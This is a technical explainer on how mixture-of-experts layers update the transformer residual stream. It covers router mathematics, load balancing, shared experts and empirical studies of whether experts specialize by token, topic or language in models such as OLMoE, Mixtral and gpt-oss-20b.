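# Mixture-of-Experts Layers as Conditional Updates to the Residual Stream

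## How a mixture-of-experts layer updates the residual stream

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that runs only part of itself on each input. In a language model, this design replaces the transformer's feed-forward layer with a set of feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Dividing work among gated experts dates from the early 1990s. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) credits the sparsely gated networks of 2017 with making the approach practical, because they kept their accuracy while running a small fraction of their parameters.

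Mixture-of-experts layers let a model have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it can store more, while limiting the arithmetic by using only some of them for each token. Qwen (2025), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a flagship model with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are used for any one token. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary "dense" model on the same data, with both using 1.3 billion parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts model reached the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens. The speedup in hours was closer to twofold, because holding 6.9 billion parameters in memory slowed each step.

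Engineers adopted the design for that saving, but it also changes how a layer updates the model's internal state, as the equation for a single layer shows.

### The layer equation

A transformer keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, this vector is a list of 2,880 numbers. It starts as a learned vector for the token and then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector for "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Each part computes an update, which the model adds to the vector instead of overwriting it.

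Write h for the state that enters a layer and u for the state after attention. In a dense transformer:

u = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = u + FFN(Norm(u))

(Attention also takes in the states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the first line and replaces the second:

n = Norm(u)

s = R n

h′ = u + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(n) + Σ Sⱼ(n)

Here R is the router, a matrix with one row per expert, so the score sᵢ is the dot product of the normalized state with row i. The first sum runs over the k experts with the highest scores, a rule called top-k routing. Eᵢ(n) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its gate weight, a number computed from the scores. The second sum covers shared experts, which run for every token; many models have none. The product gᵢEᵢ(n) is the expert's *write*, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Experts outside the top k have a gate weight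 of zero, and the model skips their computation.

The layer normalizes the state before passing it to the router and the experts, and does not normalize their output. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) include this step in their equations in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, while Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) omit it from theirs in *DeepSeekMoE* for brevity. In the root-mean-square version described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The states (1, 1) and (10, 10) therefore become the same input to the router and experts, and the layer computes the same write for both. But the layer adds that write to the original, unnormalized state, so a write that sharply changes the direction of a short vector barely changes the direction of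 a long one.

Inside, an expert is a small network of its own. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the usual form:

E(n) = W_down [ Swish(W_gate n) ⊙ (W_up n) ]

Each of the two matrices inside the brackets maps the state to a list of numbers, which may be longer or shorter than the state. Swish is a smooth function that passes large positive values and suppresses negative ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The entries of the result are the expert's neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which is a column of W_down, and the expert's output is the sum of these vectors weighted by the neurons' activations.

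Because every part only adds, the final state at a position is a plain sum:

final state = token embedding + all attention updates + all expert writes

For one token in gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and runs four experts in each, that sum contains 96 expert writes, drawn from 768 experts. The sum can be split into contributions from each expert, but these are not independent. Each write changes the input to every router and expert in later layers, so removing one would alter many of the others.

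### A worked example in two dimensions

Shrink the residual stream to two numbers and give the layer four experts, two of which run per token. Suppose attention leaves the state at u = (1, 1) and the router's scores come out at 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 2 run. For the gate weights, take the rule that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, use: a softmax over the selected scores only. A softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so Expert 1 gets e²·⁰ / (e²·⁰ + e¹·⁰) = 0.731 and Expert 2 gets the remaining 0.269. Say Expert 1 outputs (0, 2) and Expert 2 outputs (1, −1). Then

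update = 0.731 × (0, 2) + 0.269 × (1, −1) = (0.269, 1.193)

and the new state is (1.269, 2.193). Expert 3 missed selection by a tenth of a point and contributes nothing.

Now nudge the state so that Expert 3's score rises from 0.9 to 1.1, and hold the other scores and Expert 1's output fixed. (In a real model they would drift a little as well, but a state with thousands of dimensions leaves plenty of room to move one score and hardly touch the rest.) Expert 2 drops out, the gates become 0.711 and 0.289, and if Expert 3 outputs (−1, 1) the result is

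update = 0.711 × (0, 2) + 0.289 × (−1, 1) = (−0.289, 1.711)

The first coordinate has changed sign. The update stays constant while Expert 3's score rises from 0.9 towards 1.0, then jumps from (0.269, 1.193) to (−0.269, 1.731) as the score passes 1.0. The jump equals the gate weight at that score times the difference between the two experts' outputs, here 0.269 × (−2, 2). Between 1.0 and 1.1, the update changes slightly to reach its final value.

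A mixture-of-experts layer is conditional in the sense that the state determines which weights the layer applies. A dense feed-forward layer also responds to its input, since different states activate different neurons, but it applies the same weights every time, and a small enough change in the state always produces a small change in the update. A mixture-of-experts layer divides the space of possible states into regions, one for each set of selected experts, and applies a different function in each. Within a region it behaves much like a dense layer, but two almost identical states on opposite sides of a border can receive quite different updates.

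The equation doesn't determine how often these sharp changes occur in practice; only measurements on trained models can. If Experts 2 and 3 had given nearly the same output, the swap would have made little difference. Running more experts per token also makes the change less abrupt, at least when the router ranks and weights experts by the same scores. The expert on the edge of selection then has the smallest of the k gate weights. If those weights sum to one, the smallest is at most 1/k, which is half the total weight in a top-2 layer and an eighth in a top-8 layer. Even a small gate weight can still produce a large change if it multiplies a very long output vector.

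Models calculate gate weights differently, which complicates comparisons between them. OpenAI's gpt-oss models follow the same rule as Mixtral, but OLMoE, by Muennighoff and colleagues, applies the softmax to all 64 experts first and keeps the values of the selected eight. Under OLMoE's rule, the gates in the first case above would be 0.571 and 0.210, which add up to 0.781, and the update would be (0.210, 0.932). This update has the same direction as before but is 22 per cent shorter. The scores of experts that did not run affect the size of the write because they take a share of the softmax. A gate weight of 0.2 therefore does not mean the same thing in OLMoE as in Mixtral, and it is safer to compare the whole write, gate weight and output together.

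### Load balancing, small experts and shared experts

The router is trained with the rest of the model, and without some pressure to spread tokens across experts, it tends to send most of them to a few. An expert learns from a token only if it runs for that token, so an expert that is chosen often early in training improves faster and is then chosen even more. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model without this pressure and found that the first layer sent every token to a single expert. A second expert eventually received some of the tokens, but the others took up memory without being used.

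The standard remedy is load balancing, an extra term in the training objective:

L = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

The load-balancing penalty is N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router's softmax assigns to that expert. With four experts and one running per token, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1 for an even spread and about 4 when the router sends every token to one expert with near certainty. Training multiplies the penalty by a small weight, 0.01 in OLMoE, and adds it to the prediction error.

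Experts can specialize even when they receive equal numbers of tokens. For example, one could take all the punctuation and another all the numerals. Whether a balancing penalty hinders specialization depends on the pool of tokens over which it is computed. If that pool is a small batch containing only computer code, the penalty pushes the code evenly across all experts, which works against the formation of a code expert. Qwen therefore computes the penalty over the global batch to encourage specialization. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the balancing loss may be one reason why earlier studies found little specialization by subject. Balancing is also possible without a penalty. *Function Over Form* (2026) compares several balancing methods, including one that gives each expert an adjustable bias in the router. Raising the bias sends more tokens to an underused expert, and lowering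 it sends fewer to an overused one.

Dai and colleagues introduced two further changes that designers of most later models had to decide whether to adopt. They argued that in earlier models, each of a few large experts had to learn unrelated material, while several learned the same common knowledge. To address the first problem, they split experts into smaller ones and ran more of them. With 16 experts and two running, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and running eight of the resulting 64 keeps the computation per token the same but raises the number of possible sets to 4,426,165,368. Muennighoff and colleagues tested these smaller experts with computation held fixed. Going from eight experts with one running to 32 with four running improved results on two benchmarks by around 10 per cent, and going to 64 with eight running added only 1 to 2 per cent.

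Dai and colleagues proposed shared experts to reduce the duplicated knowledge. These have no router score and, in their version, no gate weight, so their writes to the residual stream work exactly as in a dense layer. When Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert in a trained model and ran one more routed expert instead, the model's prediction error on the Pile, a standard text collection, rose from 1.808 to 2.414, a very large increase. This shows that a model trained with a shared expert comes to depend on it, which is unsurprising because that expert ran on every token during training. It does not show that a model trained without a shared expert would do better with one. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model trained with a shared expert did slightly worse than one trained without, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) records no measurable gain in quality from adding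 one. Qwen dropped shared experts from its 2025 models.

### The models that recur

Most published analysis of experts uses a small group of open-weight models. The last column gives the routing sparsity, which is the share of a layer's routed experts that run for one token.

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Experts run per token | Routing sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
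| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 28 (the first is dense) | 64 routed + 2 shared | 6 routed + 2 shared | 9.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 60 routed + 4 shared | 4 routed + 4 shared | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |

The layer count for OLMoE comes from Herbst and colleagues, and the count for Qwen1.5-MoE comes from *Beyond Task-Agnostic* (2026), a study of how to run mixture-of-experts models with less communication between machines.

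The experts in this table differ greatly in size. An expert in Mixtral has 14,336 neurons and is as large as a complete feed-forward layer, while one in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons. If a study found that Mixtral's experts handle broad mixtures of text and Qwen3's handle narrow ones, the difference in size alone could explain it.

The models also differ in how they were initialized. Qwen built Qwen1.5-MoE in 2024 from a dense model, Qwen-1.8B, adding some randomness at the start. Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained OLMoE from scratch, cite reports that Mixtral also began as a dense model. The usual way to convert a dense model, called upcycling, copies its feed-forward layer once for each expert, so the experts start out nearly identical. If they still resemble each other at the end of training, the cause may be this shared starting point rather than routing.

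### Reading a state, a write or a neuron

A write is a list of thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at it what it does. The most direct way to read one uses the model's own output step. At the top of the stack a final normalization and a matrix W_U, the unembedding, turn the last state into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Since all layers add to the same vector, an intermediate state has the right shape for the same treatment, and applying it there is the logit lens:

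logits(h) = W_U Norm(h)

The result shows which tokens the model would favour if the remaining layers did not exist. Herbst and colleagues apply the lens to a single update v instead of a whole state and drop the normalization, so logits(v) = W_U v. If the vocabulary in the two-dimensional example contains only "cat", with output vector (1, 0), and "dog", with output vector (0, 1), the first update raises the "cat" logit by 0.269 and the "dog" logit by 1.193. After Expert 3 replaces Expert 2, the update lowers the "cat" logit by 0.289 and raises the "dog" logit by 1.711. Direct logit attribution is a related method that estimates how much one write to the residual stream changes a chosen token's logit, with an approximate correction for the final normalization.

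Herbst and colleagues point out that the lens gives noisy readings in early layers because the state there is still far from the output vocabulary. At any depth, the lens can also miss a write that matters only because a higher layer uses it, since such a write may have almost no effect on the logits through W_U.

Single neurons are also hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, such as legal citations and Korean place names. A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has units by storing them as nearly perpendicular directions that share units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned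 set. Researchers hope that each of these features will have one meaning. Training a sparse autoencoder for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, which is partly why experts, which are already built into the model, are an appealing unit of analysis.

### Refinement, and three open questions

Because each layer adds a small update to a persistent state, depth can be seen as iterative refinement, in which the residual stream holds a running estimate and successive layers make small corrections until it is good enough to read out. Herbst and colleagues adopt a mild form of this view when they describe components that together refine the distribution over the next token. In a stronger, uniform version, all layers do the same kind of work. There was reason to doubt uniformity even in dense models. Wang and colleagues cite work that divides depth into four stages, from assembling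 tokens into words at the bottom to sharpening the final prediction at the top. The additive equation is compatible with either version, so researchers have to test them by measuring what layers do to the state. Routing adds a complication because the correction a layer applies now depends on which experts run, and one token's expert path, the sequence of experts it visits from layer to layer, may have little in common with a neighbouring token's.

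Three questions follow. The first is whether experts specialize, and if so, whether by token, topic or function. Specialization can mean that an expert differs from its layer's average in the tokens it receives or in what it writes, and one can occur without the other. The second is how to attribute a change in the residual stream to a particular expert and compare it with a change made by another, when gate weights follow different conventions and every write alters the input to later layers. The third is whether a layer can still count as one more step in a uniform process of refinement if two tokens in it pass through different weights.

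## What the router's mathematics implies about specialization

The layer equation limits how experts can specialize, whatever they compute. Because the router is a linear map, the scores of two tokens a and b differ by

s_a − s_b = R(n_a − n_b)

and two tokens in nearly the same state get nearly the same scores. From this, Wang and colleagues argue that specialization comes from how a model arranges its states and not from the routing mechanism. They mean specialization in the tokens an expert receives. They support the argument with two propositions and a series of checks on trained models, and the propositions hold up better than the conclusion.

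### Similar states get similar scores

The simplest bound on the difference in scores is the distance between the two states times the largest factor by which R can stretch a vector. This bound is loose, because R might stretch most in a direction along which real states hardly vary. Wang and colleagues therefore take a sample of states, find the directions that account for most of their variation, and write Π for the projection onto those directions. Their Proposition 1 is

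‖R(n_a − n_b)‖ ≤ ‖RΠ‖ · ‖Π(n_a − n_b)‖ + ‖R(I − Π)(n_a − n_b)‖

The first term on the right is the distance between the states along the main directions, times the most that R can stretch a vector along them. The second term covers everything outside those directions. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1,200 of the 2,048 directions capture almost all of the difference between states, so the second term is close to zero.

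The bound works in one direction only, since states that are far apart can still get the same scores. For example, if a router has two experts with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), tokens in the states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) both get the scores 2 and 1, because neither row has any weight on the third coordinate. In gpt-oss-20b, the router has 32 rows and the state has 2,880 numbers, so a state can move in at least 2,848 independent directions without changing any score.

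Measurements from the middle layers of five models are consistent with this account. For 16 sequences of web text, Wang and colleagues plotted the distance between each pair of tokens' states against the distance between their router scores. The points form a triangle because pairs with close states all have close scores, while pairs with distant states have anything from nearly equal scores to very different ones. This supports Wang and colleagues' claim that similar states are sufficient for similar expert use, but contradicts their claim that similar states are also necessary.

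Similar scores also don't guarantee the same experts, since a token near a routing border can switch experts after a tiny change. Wang and colleagues tested this on 50,000 tokens of mathematical text. They deleted everything outside the top 1,200 directions, the part Proposition 1 treats as negligible, and ranked the experts again. The top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but for more than 40 per cent of tokens a different expert took sixth place. Some of those changes would only reorder the experts that run. Even so, the bound is a better guide to a token's first expert than to the rest of its set.

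The relationship also holds for whole passages. Wang and colleagues compared 100 sequences of web text and 100 of mathematics, and found that sequences with more similar average states used experts in more similar proportions. A web text sequence and a mathematics sequence had less similar states than two sequences from the same collection. Experts can therefore appear to specialize by subject because texts on different subjects put the model in different states.

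### Context, authorship and depth

If states determine routing, then anything that changes the state can change the experts, whether or not it has to do with topic. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" goes to largely the same experts in an everyday context as in a programming one. In later layers, after attention has mixed in more of the context, the overlap shrinks. (The developers of OpenMoE, an earlier model, had reported routing that depended on the token and hardly on its context, which Wang and colleagues attribute to insufficient training.)

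Wang and colleagues also recorded which experts were activated in three mixture-of-experts models by solutions that 60 models had written to 30 questions from a 2025 mathematics competition. For each solution, they kept the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the routing. When two different models had answered the same question, about 60 per cent of the experts in either set were in both. The overlap was about as large when one model had answered different questions, and much larger when one model had answered the same question repeatedly. The model that wrote a solution therefore affects routing about as much as the problem does.

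This evidence against topic specialization is weaker than it may seem, because all 30 questions are competition mathematics and an expert for mathematics would run for all of them. The 60 per cent overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the sets. Two random sets that each hold three quarters of a layer's experts would overlap by about as much.

In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts. Wang and colleagues then used a single handwritten paragraph to pick the 12 most active of the 32 experts, and deleted the others from the last two layers. On prompts about four different topics, prediction error rose by less than 10 per cent.

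That collapse is limited to the prompt. Once the model began to write its answer, expert use diverged, and deleting the same experts raised the error substantially. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's fixed answer format causes the collapse. Its answers open with the same few tokens whatever the question, and the late states may already encode them. Removing the formatting that marks the text as a chat weakened the collapse, and they found nothing comparable in ERNIE-4.5, a model without reasoning training. In another model, Ling-mini, only some pairs of prompts with near-identical expert use diverged during the answer, and nothing in the prompt phase predicted which. A study that counts experts only on prompts could therefore miss specialization that appears when the model writes.

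### How load balancing changes what affects routing

Token states in a layer often have a large component in common. Write each state as nᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is the shared part and the ξᵢ average to zero. If μ raises one expert's score more than another's, it does so for every token, and the load becomes uneven. Proposition 2 of Wang and colleagues shows how balancing counteracts this. They use a simplified penalty, the squared distance between the average router probabilities and an even split over N experts. For small scores the softmax is nearly linear:

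softmax(s)ⱼ ≈ 1/N + (sⱼ − s̄)/N

where s̄ is the mean score. Averaging over tokens cancels the ξ terms, which leaves

penalty ≈ (1/N²) Σⱼ [(Rμ)ⱼ − mean(Rμ)]²

The penalty reaches zero when μ adds the same amount to every expert's score. An equal addition changes neither the ranking nor the softmax, so the shared direction no longer affects routing. Real scores aren't always small, and training also adjusts the router to reduce prediction error, so Wang and colleagues expect this to happen only partially in practice.

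They found signs of it in gpt-oss-20b, which they list as trained with a balancing penalty. Its token states grow more alike with depth, but after layer 11 its router scores do not, and the router's rows have relatively little weight on the shared direction. Trinity-Mini, which balances load without a penalty, shows no such suppression. The comparison can't isolate the effect of balancing because the two models also differ in their optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes). Trinity-Mini's states also don't grow more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress.

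Proposition 2 may also explain why the pool of text used for balancing matters so much. If the pool is a few sequences of code, the features that mark text as code are part of μ, and the penalty reduces their effect on routing. In the next pool, μ may contain the features of Chinese legal text. Balancing then suppresses the directions that would help sort tokens by topic.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues had already found the effect by experiment in *Demons in the Detail* (2025). They trained models with 3.4 to 43 billion parameters and computed the balancing penalty either over the few sequences in a micro-batch (the portion of a batch that one device processes at a time) or over a much larger share of the batch. With micro-batches, no expert's selection frequency on code or mathematics exceeded 0.15. With the full batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Several kinds of Chinese text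 shared many of their most-used experts, and few of these experts were also among the most used for code.

Balancing over more sequences also improved the models. In the smallest one, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 8.167 to 8.038 when the pool grew from 4 sequences to 512. In a control, Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty over only as many tokens as a micro-batch holds, but drew them at random from the full batch. Perplexity was 8.041, so nearly all of the gain came from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens. This fits Proposition 2, because randomly drawn tokens don't share a topic. In a longer run of 100,000 steps, switching to the large pool after 10,000 steps recovered only a little over half of the improvement, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to routers settling early. They measured specialization only by how often each expert was selected,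 which shows what tokens the experts receive but doesn't measure what the experts write to the residual stream.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, repeated the test on text with known groups, using Wikipedia articles in eight languages chosen for their different scripts. For each expert, they measured the share of its tokens that came from its most common language, excluding tokens such as digits that occur in all eight. Across 98 configurations, balancing over more sequences improved the trade-off between language specialization and even load. The choice of balancing method made little difference once the number of sequences was large, and the findings held in a model 35 times larger.

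They also built a reference router that reserved four experts for each language. Forcing every token to follow it gave worse predictions than letting the router learn. But even in this simple case, forcing only the half of the tokens most typical of their language, and leaving the rest free, gave better predictions than any learned router they tested.

### Does specialization belong to the representation?

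These experiments count against the conclusion that specialization belongs to the representation and not to the router. Proposition 1 holds for any matrix R, so it can't explain why a model ends up with one R rather than another, and Proposition 2 is itself a result about R. In the example with three coordinates, if one expert runs per token and the second expert's row changes to (0, 0, 1), the states stay the same, but the first token's scores become 2 and 0 and the second token's become 2 and 9, so the tokens now go to different experts. If the third coordinate marked topic, the new router would sort by topic, unlike the old one. R determines which differences between the tokens' states affect routing.

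The best evidence for the representation's importance comes from models with an untrained router. In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) trained small language models with eight experts per layer. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 26.7 with a learned router, 27.0 with a fixed random matrix, and 27.4 when they used eight coordinates of the state as the expert scores. Picking experts at random for each token gave 34.6, slightly worse than the 33.6 of a dense model. So the router's weights hardly needed training, as long as its choices depended on the state.

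But the states had adapted to the router. After training, the coordinates that Mohamud and colleagues used as scores separated tokens by expert more clearly than randomly chosen coordinates did. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, had derived a reason for such adaptation. When training computes how the state should change to reduce the error, the path through the gate weights contributes

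Σⱼ cⱼ rⱼ

where rⱼ is row j of the router and cⱼ is a number that depends on the error and the gate weights. This pushes states towards combinations of the router's rows. Chi and colleagues worried that states would collapse into as few dimensions as there are experts. A second path runs through the experts' own weights, so the router is only one influence on the states. Still, the arrangement of states that is supposed to explain routing is partly a product of routing, and neither comes first.

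The argument also doesn't show that experts specialize in what they write to the residual stream. If every expert in a layer were replaced with a copy of the same network, that layer's router scores wouldn't change and Proposition 1 would still hold. The experts would then specialize only in the tokens they receive.

### Why router rows and expert weights come to match

In practice, training links the choice of an expert to what the expert computes. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trace the link to the gradients, the quantities that tell training how to change each weight. Suppose the router sends a token with state n to expert i. The expert's score is the dot product of n with the router row rᵢ. Inside the expert, each neuron also begins with dot products, between n and the rows of W_gate and W_up. The gradient of a dot product with respect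 to one vector is the other vector, so

gradient for rᵢ = γ n

gradient for w = δ n

where w is any row of the expert's two input matrices, and γ and δ are single numbers. Over training, the router row and the expert's input weights both build up weighted sums of the states that the router sent to that expert.

When an expert does not run on a token, its router row gets no gradient from that token's prediction error under Mixtral's rule for gate weights. The row does get a gradient under OLMoE's rule, because every expert's score affects the gate weights.

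Shared directions at each training step don't guarantee a match after training, because γ and δ can have opposite signs and AdamW, a common optimizer, rescales each coordinate separately. Ahrac and colleagues therefore tested for a match in three trained models, using 1,000 Wikipedia titles as input. Among selected experts, higher router scores were associated with larger preactivations, which are the vectors W_gate n and W_up n before the expert combines them. They also compared selected and unselected experts on the same tokens. The table gives the average difference in the length of each vector, in standard deviations, and the number of layers in which selected experts had the longer vector.

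| Model | W_gate n: difference | Layers | W_up n: difference | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | 16 of 16 | +0.292 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 | 48 of 48 | −0.014 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 | 22 of 40 | +0.281 | 39 of 40 |

Only OLMoE shows a clear difference in both lists. In Qwen3 the difference appears in the gate list, and in DeepSeek it appears almost only in the other list, so the strength of the coupling depends on the model. The measure is also coarse, because the length of W_gate n ignores sign while Swish suppresses negative entries. An expert can therefore have a large length and still produce a small output.

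Ahrac and colleagues ran a more direct test in OLMoE. One layer at a time, they removed the router row's direction from the input to the selected experts, while keeping the selection and gate weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised prediction error by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing each of 32 comparison directions taken from the same experts' weights. The router's direction was the most damaging of all 33 to remove in only one layer, but it ranked among the top five in 14. The experts' computation evidently depends on some of the same information used to select them.

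Ahrac and colleagues argue that the balancing penalty breaks this coupling. The penalty uses a softmax over all experts, so every token moves every router row along that token's state, and all the rows accumulate the average state. They trained two models from the same starting weights, one with the penalty and one with adjustable biases instead. At three depths, the average cosine similarity between rows (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the penalty, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the biases. The model with the balancing penalty also had a penalty on large scores, which may account for part of the gap.

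This is consistent with Proposition 2, in which balancing stops the shared direction μ from affecting routing. The proposition requires μ to add the same amount to every score, but that amount need not be zero. Rows that all contain the same amount of μ meet this condition and are also more similar to each other. Similar rows are therefore weak evidence of damage, because a component common to all rows cancels when the router ranks the experts. OLMoE, which was trained with a balancing penalty, shows the clearest coupling of the three models in the table.

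Ahrac and colleagues tested how much of a router's function is to summarize the states sent to each expert. They replaced each router row with a running average of those states and scored tokens by cosine similarity to it. Training perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router that also used biases to balance load. The gap was largest for rare tokens and for tokens near the border between experts, which an average represents poorly.

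None of these tests shows whether two experts produce different outputs. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (Omi, Sen and Farhadi, 2025) measures this by running all experts on the same tokens and averaging the cosine similarity of their outputs. Omi and colleagues suspected that uniform balancing scatters similar tokens over several experts, which then learn the same things. When they replaced the usual penalty with one that pushes the router's rows towards being perpendicular to one another, perplexity in their larger model fell from 8.517 to 8.304. Wang and colleagues object that such rows can also be perpendicular to the main directions of the data, in which case the router would miss most of the differences between tokens.

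In each model's least redundant layer, the similarity of expert outputs fell from 0.0241 to 0.0028. The relative drop is large, but both values are close to zero, so the outputs in that layer were nearly perpendicular on average even under the ordinary penalty. A few experts could also be close copies of each other without raising the average over all pairs by much.

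## What routing counts show about tokens, topics and languages

The simplest test for specialization is to run text through a model, record which experts the router picks for each token, and compare the totals for different kinds of text. These counts measure specialization in the tokens that experts receive. Researchers have used them to argue variously that routing follows individual tokens, syntax or topic, or that it barely depends on the text. Much of the disagreement arises because they counted different things and used different baselines.

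### Counts need a baseline

Muennighoff and colleagues measure an expert's specialization in a domain, such as books or arXiv papers, by the share of that domain's tokens it receives:

share = (tokens from the domain for which the expert is in the top k) / (all tokens from the domain)

If a layer sends each token to k of its N experts and spreads tokens evenly, each expert receives k/N of the tokens. This share equals the layer's routing sparsity, which is 12.5 per cent for OLMoE (8 of 64), 9.4 per cent for DeepSeekMoE 16B (6 of 64) and 25 per cent for Mixtral (2 of 8). An expert that receives 20 per cent of a domain's tokens is therefore above the even share in OLMoE but below it in Mixtral. Jiang and colleagues give Mixtral's baseline as 12.5 per cent, which is correct as a share of all expert choices, since the router makes two per token.

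This baseline can still mislead. An expert that receives 30 per cent of legal text may also receive 30 per cent of everything else, in which case it is just busy. Dividing by the expert's overall share removes this effect, and Bayes' rule gives two equivalent ways to write the result:

P(expert | domain) / P(expert) = P(domain | expert) / P(domain)

The left side compares the expert's share of the domain's tokens with its share of all tokens, and the right side compares the domain's share of the expert's tokens with the domain's share of the corpus. If load balancing worked perfectly, P(expert) would be k/N for every expert, so the simpler baseline would be enough. But balancing applies to an average over the training data, so some experts can look overloaded on a test corpus with a different mix of text.

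Word frequency is harder to correct for. Suppose an expert receives every newline and equals sign, plus a tenth of all other tokens. If those two symbols make up 20 per cent of the tokens in computer code and 2 per cent in novels, the expert receives 28 per cent of the code and about 12 per cent of the novels. It looks like a code expert, although the router responded only to the identity of each token. Testing for topic requires comparing the same words in texts on different topics, and the domain counts for OpenMoE, Mixtral and OLMoE don't include that comparison.

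Tokens shared between languages also limit how specialized an expert could look. Falke and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the language of each token in their eight-language test, and it was right only 79 per cent of the time, because digits, punctuation and names occur in every language. Even a router that sorted text by language as well as possible would have no obvious expert for many tokens.

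### Three early models

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gave one of the first detailed analyses of routing in an open model. Each MoE layer had 32 experts and ran two per token, so even routing would send 6.25 per cent of tokens to each expert. Web pages, books, code and scientific papers all spread almost evenly over the experts, as did programs in four programming languages. Individual tokens were routed much less evenly. The fragments "ed" and "an" each went to the same few experts in all kinds of sentences. One expert received "have", "has" and "had", and another received "can", "will" and "would".

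One expert received somewhat more code and mathematics than the others. Xue and colleagues attributed this to tokens such as "=" and the newline, which were among the expert's most common. They found clearer specialization by natural language. For example, Japanese and Korean shared a heavily used expert. But their tokenizer usually gives different languages different tokens, so this could also be routing by token.

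Jiang and colleagues compared routing across subsets of the Pile in Mixtral's first, middle and last layers. Physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers had very similar distributions over the experts. The one exception was a set of synthetic mathematics problems, whose distribution differed slightly. They also coloured each token in a few samples by its first expert. Indentation in Python code always went to the same experts, and words such as "self" often went to one expert even when they consisted of several tokens. They concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic, though the token-level evidence comes only from visual inspection of those samples.

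In OLMoE, by contrast, Muennighoff and colleagues found that many experts received well over or well under 12.5 per cent of the tokens from distinctive kinds of text, while tokens from general web text were spread much more evenly. In the first layer, one expert received nearly all arXiv tokens. Word frequency can't easily explain a share that large, because arXiv papers also contain common words such as "the" and "of". The first layer's attention may have added some context before the router runs.

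Elsewhere in OLMoE, vocabulary explains more of the pattern. Muennighoff and colleagues also measured vocabulary specialization, the share of a single token's occurrences that go to one expert. In layer 7, one expert received "grandmother", "brother" and "daughter", and another received units of measurement. The family expert was among the most used on books, while the measurement expert was used heavily on arXiv papers and code but not on books. Some of the most striking percentages are based on little data, because the analysis included tokens that appeared as few as ten times.

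The three models differ in several ways. OpenMoE had been trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and OLMoE on 5 trillion. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, all very large, and both Xue and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that its experts specialize weakly because it probably started as a dense model. Muennighoff and colleagues applied their own domain measure to Mixtral and found shares close to 25 per cent in every layer, so the contrast with OLMoE is not an artefact of different methods. Xue and colleagues found that DeepSeekMoE, which was trained from scratch, has the same strong link between tokens and experts as OpenMoE, while Mixtral does not. This fits the dense-start explanation but doesn't rule out the size or number of Mixtral's experts as the cause.

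Training length is a less convincing explanation, although Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick proposed it for OpenMoE. After 1 per cent of OLMoE's training, up to 60 per cent of expert choices already matched those of the final model, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. After 40 per cent of training, about 80 per cent matched. Xue and colleagues also saw little change between their checkpoints, even after sharply reducing the amount of code in the training data. If routing settles this early, longer training alone is unlikely to make a router that follows tokens follow topics instead, though later changes in expert choices could still matter.

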